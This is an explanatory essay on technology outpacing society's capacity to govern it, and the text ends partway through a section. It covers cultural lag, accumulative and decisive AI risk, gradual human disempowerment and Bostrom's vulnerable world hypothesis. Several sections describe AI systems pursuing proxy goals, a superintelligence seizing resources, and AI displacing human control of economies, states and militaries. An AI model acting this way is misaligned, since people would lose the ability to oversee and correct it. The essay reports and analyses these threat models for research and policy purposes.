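# When technological progress outpaces society's capacity to manage it: gradual danger, warning signs and the debate over speed

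## What it means for progress to outpace society

Technological progress outpaces society when people gain new powers faster than they learn to use them safely. A technology's power is what it lets people do, including how far its effects reach and how much harm a mistake or an attack can cause. Management capacity is a society's ability to notice, understand, regulate and recover from those effects. It includes laws and regulators as well as scientific knowledge, insurance, professional training and ordinary habits.

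In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016) writes that societies have usually learned to manage their inventions by making mistakes and correcting them. Cars, for example, came before driving schools, seat belts and airbags. Learning from mistakes works as long as people survive them. Tegmark doubts that this method suits nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) or very capable artificial intelligence, where the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

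This kind of danger can grow gradually. A substance can build up in lungs or in the upper atmosphere for decades while each year's addition looks too small to worry about. Much of the historical record comes from asbestos, antibiotics and ozone-depleting chemicals, and AI is the main current case.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn called this problem cultural lag. He distinguished material culture (houses, machines, factories, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things. Material culture usually changes first. The old customs then persist for a time, which Ogburn called a period of maladjustment.

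Ogburn's most fully developed case was industrial accidents in the United States. Accidents were few on farms and in small workshops, and the common law of negligence, under which an injured worker could sue an employer who was at fault, worked tolerably well. Then factories and railways multiplied the injuries. Courts let employers escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk on taking the job, or had been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Legislatures and judges gradually softened these defences, but in a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured still received nothing. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but forty had one by 1920. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. By applying accident rates from the 1910s to earlier employment figures, he estimated that some 300,000 men had died in industrial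 accidents between 1870 and 1910.

Ogburn attributed the delay to factors such as state legislatures that met only every two years, and to the fact that the workers who needed the change were not the people who had to enact it or pay for it. Ignorance does not explain it, since Germany already had a compensation scheme in 1884. Ogburn also acknowledged a weakness in his method. Dating the start of a lag requires judging when society should have acted, and each newly invented reform makes the existing arrangement look late. Anyone who tries to measure governance lag today has the same problem.

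Ogburn's lag eventually ended. Industrial accidents killed a great many people, but American society survived and passed the laws. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann considered what happens when the effects of technology reach the whole planet.

Von Neumann's argument starts from human reaction times and habits, which hardly change. Because of them, faster machines and communications had mainly enlarged the territory that industry, trade or war covered in a given time, rather than shortening the time they took. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial countries absorbed the resulting tensions by spreading over more of the earth and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s, von Neumann thought, they were running out of room. Nuclear weapons already worked on a global scale and he expected climate control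 to follow, but political authority remained national, which left the world, in his words, "undersized and underorganized" for its technology.

He rejected the obvious remedy of banning the dangerous inventions. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to keep apart for long, and he observed that attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed for perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of that could exist only if the underlying international problem had already disappeared. He added that prohibition ran against the whole spirit of the industrial age. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", with no guarantee of success.

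Some of the essay has aged badly. Von Neumann thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a huge scale, and neither happened. He did warn that most first guesses about technology's social effects turn out wrong. His argument about scale does not depend on those forecasts, and one passing remark has held up very well. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, a change nobody had decided to make.

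In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people tend to learn which decisions about a technology are correct only when it is too late. Under the Collingridge dilemma, society can steer a technology most easily while it is young, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) traces the dilemma through later writing on innovation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the harms stay hidden for so long because young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only after people have deployed them at scale and arranged economic and social life around them.

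Faster lawmaking alone would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight still would not know what the law should contain. Collingridge proposed that societies keep several technical options open at once and favour designs that still work tolerably when someone has made an error. By his reasoning, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large, expensive ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these proposals.

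Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than law and regulation. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of privacy rules, which often fail because they describe a technology as it was when the rules were written. In another example, the US Congress tied certain clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, in the same statute that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements to the letter would make no sense. Congress had written the law as if scientific knowledge would not change, which is not quite the same problem as legislating too late.

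For this reason, the term "governance lag" now usually covers more than delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots and other physical machines that run on AI, defines it as the delay and the mismatch in ability between a measurable change in how a technology is used and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. A regulator might respond within weeks to every robot it hears about and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of their robots.

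### Power, wisdom and the chance of catastrophe

Ogburn and the legal scholars were mostly concerned with injured workers and outdated statutes. Others have written about the survival of humanity, and they tend to contrast power with wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who belonged to the team that first identified the possibility of a "nuclear winter" after a nuclear war, wrote in 1994 that humans had become powerful without becoming proportionately wiser. In his last book he asked readers to imagine a handgun whose effect takes decades to appear, so that neither the shooter nor the victim knows about the wound until then. The image illustrates gradual danger well, because people usually become careful after they see someone get hurt, but here the injury becomes apparent long after the shot.

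The best-known recent version of this contrast comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020). He argues that humans have become powerful enough to destroy their entire future, while their wisdom has grown only falteringly and "lags dangerously behind". By wisdom he means qualities such as maturity, coordination and foresight. He fears an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he dated the change to the atomic bomb, which in his view raised the risk from human action above the risk from natural causes such as asteroids. He sees the present as a uniquely dangerous stretch of a longer journey, and he does not think humanity can escape the danger simply by turning back.

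Wisdom in this sense includes more than the capacity to manage technology, since a country might have excellent regulators but terrible aims. Neither technological progress nor wisdom has a unit, so nobody can measure the gap between them. The chance of catastrophe is easier to define formally, at least in principle, and a few definitions help clarify the arguments about speed.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. (If the rate changes from year to year, this means the area under its curve.) Over any very short interval the chance of coming through safely is one minus the hazard for that interval. Multiplying the chances for all the intervals together gives the probability S of surviving the whole period:

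S = exp(−cumulative risk)

If the hazard rate is a constant 0.2% a year (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate), the cumulative risk over a century is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is S = exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 18%. This is slightly less than the 20% given by simple addition, because the risk in later years applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. Unlike a probability, cumulative risk can exceed 1. Over a thousand years at the same rate, it reaches 2, and the chance of survival drops to about 14%.

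A danger that looks negligible in any one year is almost certain to strike if it continues for long enough. Humanity can keep a good chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls fast enough for the total risk to stay small. Ord thinks the risk is rising, which is part of why he calls the present position "unsustainable."

The effect of speed depends on where the hazard comes from. State risk lasts for as long as society remains at a given level of technology. Every year, a civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids runs a small risk from them, and one that keeps large nuclear arsenals risks war by accident. Each further year adds to the total, which is a reason to leave that condition quickly. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology. It may depend much more on how carefully people do this than on how many years they wait beforehand, which is a reason for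 patience. The same invention can bring both kinds of risk. Building the first atomic bombs carried transition risk, and keeping nuclear arsenals has carried state risk ever since. A slower pace can therefore reduce one part of cumulative risk while increasing another, and the formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but nobody can estimate the hazard rate for human extinction this way. Anyone making the estimate must belong to a humanity that has survived, so the historical record would show no extinction even if the risk had been high. Estimates of existential risk therefore rest on judgement, and the arithmetic is mainly useful for showing what follows from that judgement.

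### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers often conflate three claims: that a gap exists between technology and society's capacity to manage it, that the gap is widening, and that it is dangerous. Ord makes all three within a few sentences in his passage on power and wisdom. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The easiest claim to support is that gaps exist. Ogburn's half-century of uncompensated injuries is a clear example, and few people think legislatures move quickly. A widening gap is harder to show, because it requires comparing two trends. Marchant and colleagues argue that computing power and DNA sequencing have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades. The growth curves alone would establish only that technology is moving fast. Ogburn's case is not evidence of a widening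 gap, since that gap opened and then closed.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the gap is dangerous. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) accepts that rule-making is slow and often out of date, but argues that lawmakers should stop trying to keep up with technology. He argues that general law on fraud, contracts and liability for harm already covers most of what new inventions do, whereas hurried statutes lock in early designs and protect large incumbent firms. On this view, much of the apparent gap is simply the law being stable, as it should be. The introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book considers a milder view, that society might accept the gap as inevitable and learn to live with it. It rejects this because courts and legislators who do not understand a technology cannot settle the disputes it causes, which is a real harm but far less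 serious than the end of civilisation.

Tegmark offers a way to reconcile some of this. He thinks it was acceptable for wisdom to lag in the past because it could catch up when people needed it to. On this view, the danger depends less on how long the delay lasts than on what can happen during it. The rules for a household gadget could fall further behind every year and cause only irritation, but a gap that never widens can still be lethal. With the constant hazard rate of 0.2% a year, for example, the yearly risk never grows, but the chance of having escaped it keeps shrinking.

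### Five views and four questions

People who accept that technology often runs ahead of society still draw very different conclusions. Five views recur:

- Danger accumulates. Many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived destroys it, a pattern known as accumulative risk.
- Danger comes in one decisive event, abrupt and overwhelming.
- Society adapts. People notice problems and correct them as they go, as they have before.
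- Faster progress is safer, because it brings protective technologies sooner and shortens the time that humanity spends exposed.
- Progress should wait for reflection. Humanity should first reach safety and settle what it values, in a "long reflection", before it takes irreversible steps.

Four questions divide them:

1. Does governance lag behind technology, and can anyone measure by how much?
2. Can people recognise warning signs and act on them in time?
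3. Do small harms add up to an irreversible loss?
4. Can anyone control the pace of progress, and would people use the extra time well?

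## The view that danger builds up gradually

A society can take on a large risk without anyone deciding to, if it judges each new technology separately. Suppose a government acts only against technologies that add at least 0.1% a year to the chance of catastrophe, and that fifty technologies each add 0.01%. (The figures are invented.) Every technology stays a factor of ten below the threshold, so the government lets all fifty through. Together they bring the hazard rate to 0.5% a year, five times the level that would have prompted action against a single invention. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then

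1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Any one of the fifty alone would have produced a chance of about 1%. This is risk creep, the growth of total risk through steps that are each too small to trigger a response.

If society instead adopts the technologies gradually, one every two years, the chance of catastrophe in the first century is about 22.5%. A society that survives enters the second century with all fifty in use and faces the full 39% chance. The hazard rate never rises by more than 0.01 percentage points in a year, so there is never an obvious moment to object.

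*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) explains that people keep accepting tiny risks of total ruin because the argument that justified the first exposure justifies the next one equally well. If each exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin reaches one half after about 6,900 exposures. The paper concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion does not follow if each new exposure is sufficiently safer than the last.

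The fifty-technology sum also holds each risk constant, although engineers often make a technology safer as they gain experience with it. And it treats the risks as separate. If several technologies were dangerous because of one shared weakness, such as poor detection of new diseases, fixing that weakness would lower all those risks at once. Interactions between technologies could also raise the total above the simple sum.

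An obvious remedy is to limit the total risk instead of the risk from each technology. A government that held the total to 0.1% a year could allow each of the fifty technologies only 0.002%, and would still face about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe per century. Someone would also have to add up the risks, which is awkward when regulators mostly deal with one industry at a time.

Safety engineers call a small-scale version of this problem creeping change. *A new hazard identification methodology can identify creeping changes*, published in The Chemical Engineer, gives the example of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that had a fourfold rise in fuel leaks between 1983 and 2006. People regarded small leaks as inevitable on large, old aircraft, and treated each one as a separate incident that did not threaten safety. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and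 all fourteen people on board died. Creeping changes often go without a hazard study because nobody planned them.

### From local harms to collapse

In the fifty-technology sum, each technology either destroys civilisation by itself or does no damage at all. Risk can also accumulate through harms that could never destroy civilisation alone but leave it less able to withstand the next shock. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that research on existential risk had concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, and had paid too little attention to how vulnerable and exposed societies are when something goes wrong. An ordinary shock might destroy a civilisation that is vulnerable enough.

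In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a similar idea for AI. Her accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

The process starts with local harms from many AI systems. Forged videos mislead voters, automation puts people out of work, and criminals break into household devices. Any of these can be serious for the people involved without threatening humanity.

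Some of the damage outlasts the incident. People who have seen too many forgeries, for example, may stop believing genuine warnings. As these effects build up, society gets worse at correcting itself, and each new disruption is more likely to reinforce existing problems. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but in her account society becomes more fragile overall.

The harms also spread, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. AI systems can also pass on errors when one builds on another's faulty output. Both patterns also occur outside AI. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades across a market, and the failure of one power station can bring down others on the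 same grid.

Eventually a modest disturbance that a healthier society would have absorbed pushes a weakened one past a threshold. Failures in one system then cause failures in others faster than people can repair them. If the damage also destroys the means of recovery, the collapse is permanent.

To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.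 Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how the parts of the hypothesis fit together, but the cyberattack is an odd example of a modest trigger. A simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for any society, and the harms that come before it are also serious. Someone who expects catastrophe to come from one overwhelming event could say that the cyberattack is that event. The two readings differ on whether the same attack would have destroyed a society in good condition. If it would not have, the accumulated damage was an essential part of the cause.

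#### Why a complex society might not recover

Irreversibility is the hardest part of the hypothesis to justify. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Tighter connection explains how a failure could reach every region at once, leaving none unharmed to help the others rebuild, but it does not show that rebuilding would be impossible. Most of the economies that COVID-19 disrupted did recover.

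Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, offers a more specific mechanism that requires neither malice nor misuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball, because useful technologies build on one another and make the whole system more fragile.

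His example is farming. The most efficient farms once needed an iron mine, a blacksmith to make ploughs, and draught animals. A modern farm may depend on futures markets, satellite positioning, semiconductor factories, and software running on distant servers. Each addition raises output, but its failure could also interrupt the food supply.

This fragility becomes an existential danger only if people fail to notice or address it until they can no longer reverse it, and if going back to simpler methods is no longer practical. Failures must also be rare enough for people to build several more layers on top of an unsafe system before it breaks. Reliability can add to the danger because small failures prompt investigations and attract money for repairs. A system that hardly ever fails can become steadily more complex without anyone checking how it might fail on a large scale. Companies also have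 too little reason to check, since a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may do far more harm to everyone else.

Manheim acknowledges that even a near-complete collapse of food supplies would probably leave some self-sufficient group alive. He replies that the shortages would develop slowly enough for hungry people to find such groups and fight over what they had. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that it would happen everywhere. He also names developments that could reverse the trend, including computer networks that keep working when parts of them fail, resources so abundant that spare capacity becomes cheap, and simulations that expose hidden dependencies. His argument holds only if efficiency continues to take priority over robustness in at least one system that people cannot live without.

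Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need ways to identify the thresholds she describes, and proposes computer simulations as a next step. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulation is less plausible than a decisive event. That seems fair, although it does not show how likely either one is.

#### Why the distinction matters for AI ethics and AI safety

Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with the decisive hypothesis, under which the danger lies in an abrupt, overwhelming event. The usual scenario involves a single superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) that pursues the wrong goal. Such a system could affect every part of society at once. Each resource it acquired would help it acquire more, and nothing would counteract this growth. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each damage particular parts of society, and the damage becomes dangerous as it spreads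 and combines, which can lead to the same collapse.

They call for different precautions, however, and Kasirzadeh wants governments to take both. To guard against a decisive event, she recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. To guard against accumulation, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

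Kasirzadeh also wants to connect two groups of researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation, while AI safety researchers often concentrate on extinction or the loss of human control. She cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, said that the worries of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears, and reducing them would serve both groups' aims. She does not extend this to every social harm. A biased hiring program could treat thousands of people unjustly without making civilisation any more likely to collapse, though the injustice would still be reason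 enough to fix it.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Danger can also build up without anything that looks like a collapse. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for futures in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version closer to the present in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure than the ones they really care about. For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime. In his account, people gradually lose the ability to steer society through reasoning as powerful systems pursue more of these targets.

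The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who published it in January 2025 and later that year as a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. The economy, the state and other large social systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
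2. People keep these systems responsive in two ways. They influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
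5. The systems influence one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the drift continues across all of them, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. An employer who needs skilled staff has to offer pay and conditions they will accept. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative, even if its rulers care nothing for the public. Workers can strike, officials can leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rulers and owners have therefore had to give some weight to other people's wishes, whatever the constitution says. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a modern society operate without it.

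AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need for people to do them. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator asked, since the operator might be a company seeking profit or a ministry trying to cut costs.

The reinforcement in the fifth claim works mainly by disabling the ways a society corrects its problems. The state can regulate an economy that serves people badly, and voters can replace a government that does, provided they know enough about what it has done. But companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying and campaigns, and a government that competes with other states may welcome faster automation. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, and keeps many of them company, it can affect what they think is normal, including how much authority machines should have.

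#### How a state might come to need its citizens less

Taxes offer a concrete example. Take an economy worth 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits, with a 30% tax on wages and a 20% tax on profits. The state collects 18 units from wages and 8 from profits, so about 69% of its revenue comes from people's work. Now suppose that AI doubles the economy to 200 units while wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 180. At the same tax rates the state collects 6 units from wages and 36 from profits. Its revenue has risen from 26 to 42, but only 14% of it comes from work. (These figures are also invented.)

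The state is richer and could afford to look after its citizens better, but its incentives have changed. A strike or epidemic that halved wages would cost the state 35% of its revenue in the first economy and 7% in the second. Money spent on schools and hospitals no longer comes back as higher income tax, while a threat by a few AI companies to move abroad now alarms the government. If AI also does the work of clerks, tax inspectors and police, the government needs less cooperation from the public to govern. Elections may continue, but other pressures that once supported them have weakened.

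States that rely on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison, and political scientists have long argued that such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Income that does not depend on citizens' work therefore does not by itself determine how responsive a government is, and strong institutions may well survive it if they exist before the money arrives.

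The state has also always needed people in its armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will keep replacing human operators with AI because it is faster, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. Operations would then become too complex for the remaining humans to oversee meaningfully. The paper suggests that even adversaries have an interest in preserving human authority in each other's forces, since fully autonomous systems might pursue military objectives without compassion. It also raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could permit human disobedience, without which a soldier's refusal to fire would no longer protect anyone.

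None of this is an existential catastrophe unless it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that a low value describes only the situation at the time of the assessment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this standard, people could be numerous, prosperous and still hold formal authority, yet have lost control of their future. They could also go through a long period of weakness and recover. The scale doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so the value could be high even if a few hundred of them made every important decision.

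### Would people notice and stop it?

The most natural objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and act. Owners can dismiss a manager or switch off a system that works against them. Opponents can easily campaign against politicians who let living conditions deteriorate. If media companies began producing propaganda for machine rule, customers could go elsewhere. Unless AI systems lie to their users on a large scale, it is difficult to see how everyone could remain unaware of a disaster until it was too late.

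Defenders of the argument reply that awareness is often not enough. An executive may recognise that automating every decision is bad for society but also that a competitor will do it anyway. Stopping is much easier within one company than across an industry or between rival states. Defenders usually compare this to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and still have not done enough. Attention to slowly developing threats also tends to fluctuate. And there may be little wrongdoing to expose, because much of the harm could come from companies and agencies pursuing legal goals very efficiently.

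Critics reasonably dispute at least part of this, because competition between people normally moves power from some people to others, and it is not obvious why it should move power away from people altogether. A shareholder or president who wants to stay in charge has a selfish reason to prevent that, with or without a treaty. Defenders respond that leaders are less free than they look. A chief executive who insists on considering every decision for a week may lose to one who lets AI decide in seconds, so the leaders who remain will be those who delegated most. How serious this is depends on how much it costs to keep a human in charge. Law or custom could probably preserve human control if it cost a company 1% of its profits, but competition would be much harder to resist if it cost half.

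### Would AI advisers warn them?

Suppose developers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their users intend. People could then ask an AI more capable than any human expert whether a proposed way of running a company or government would eventually leave them powerless, and choose something else if the answer was yes. Many critics regard this as the main reason not to expect disempowerment.

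Part of the reply is that good advice to individuals does not solve a problem that requires collective action. If half of the world's decision-makers let their advisers negotiate an agreement against reckless automation and the other half refuse, the race continues. An obedient adviser will also go along with a person who wants short-term success or prefers not to question a cherished belief. An adviser that overrode such wishes for the person's own good would be steering its user, which is close to the loss of control that everyone hoped to avoid. Finally, companies and ministries will deploy many of the most powerful systems, which may serve the organisation before any individual in it.

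These replies weaken the objection without refuting it. Capable advisers might also make agreements easier to negotiate and verify, and there are no such easy agreements in the pessimistic account. Critics add that not everyone needs to be wise, because the people who listen to their advisers will keep their influence even as others lose theirs.

The result could be a severe concentration of power, which many of the critics fear. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not really an existential threat by itself. That distinction might not comfort someone with no job or political influence, but it matters for the sixth claim because a small group that still controlled the machines could later decide to share power again.

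### Would ownership or redistribution be enough?

People who no longer earn wages could still receive income from automation. Ordinary savers who hold shares in the companies that profit from AI receive part of the gains, and governments could tax the rest and distribute it to people who lose their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes this position in defending a new kind of human-owned company for AI agents. Other kinds of disempowerment have a political remedy, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

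Ownership may be less secure than it sounds. Owners spend part of their returns on living expenses, and some of the fastest growth may occur in ventures that ordinary savers cannot buy into. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and their holdings grow by 5% a year, while the other 10%, which no person effectively controls, grows by 8%. After fifty years the human share is about 69%. After a hundred it is about 35%, even though the owners are more than 130 times richer. The example assumes that some capital has already escaped human control, which critics would dispute. Companies today mostly serve their shareholders, and a society could refuse to give AI systems property rights and so keep legal ownership in human hands.

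*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) disputes the idea that people's shrinking share might not matter in a richer world, where they would need only a tiny fraction of the economy. In its formal model of an AI that does not care about humans, the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI's dependence on them ends. People's bargaining position then protects them only while that dependence and what the AI would lose in a conflict together exceed the share that people need. Growth does not help, because a larger economy gives an indifferent AI no new reason to provide for anyone. People also need land, food and energy, and an AI that wanted the same resources could outbid them.

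The model barely covers an AI that cares about humans or reliably obeys them. It also allows for redistribution laws, which would keep people better off than they were before AI if the laws still bound after people had lost their bargaining power. Whether they would bind depends on who enforces them. Courts and tax offices that answer to voters could keep collecting and distributing the money for as long as voters wanted. If those offices already ran on AI systems that no elected government could replace, people would be relying on the systems to keep paying.

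## The view that danger comes in one decisive event

Toby Ord thinks a true existential catastrophe must happen on an identifiable day, whereas people who lose their influence gradually might never be able to name the day they lost it. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord treats a catastrophe as one event rather than several that add up to something bad, and calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history".

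Ord's definition is more about finality than speed, though Kasirzadeh reads it as a claim about sudden events. Ord groups extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dystopia together because nobody can undo them. They can come about slowly, and he then dates the catastrophe by its point of no return. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his example of climate change. If people in this century all but guaranteed a fatal climate for a later one, the catastrophe would have happened in this century. People who lived through the decisive moment might not have noticed it.

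Most slow harms do not end in extinction. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore holds that a prediction of extinction needs its own argument, which must explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

On this view, slow harms matter mainly as what Ord calls risk factors, conditions that make a decisive event more likely. As an invented example, suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of ending civilisation this century if the great powers cooperate and a 3% chance if they are hostile, and that cooperation and hostility are equally likely. The overall chance is then 2%, so the possibility of hostility doubles the risk, even though hostility alone would not end civilisation.

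### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most general argument for expecting a decisive event. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have not been especially careful and cannot uninvent a technology.

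Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and someone would eventually have rediscovered the secret. No government could have removed all glass and metal from circulation. Sooner or later any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and a few people would have done it. The world escaped this because of a fact about physics, not because of the quality of its institutions.

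Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
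2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

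#### Four kinds of black ball

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that makes mass destruction too easy, as in the example of the glass and the battery. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. The more damage a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort but could kill billions from a single release would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

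In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. By the mid-1960s each nuclear superpower could retaliate after an attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. If the submarines had been easy to track, whichever side fired first might have survived relatively unharmed, and both would have been under strong pressure to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing to a more reckless rival.

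In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. He guesses that even a saving of less than 1% of annual income might persuade half the world's people to do something that would ruin civilisation if that many did it.

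Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that devastates civilisation by accident when people first use it, even if no rivalry forces them to hurry. For example, a particle-physics experiment might set off a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, an American thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six because scientists had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

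The warming example would fit just as well in an account of gradual danger, since no single emission is decisive. Bostrom can include it because his hypothesis is about what happens by default after the invention, however long that takes.

#### The remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop technological development. This would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere and would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he also counts as an existential catastrophe. Holding back a few especially dangerous lines of research is more realistic and can delay the danger, but it offers no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence.

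Another approach is to change people's motives. This might work for a handful of rival states, but it would do little to reduce the danger from individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few people could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive technology.

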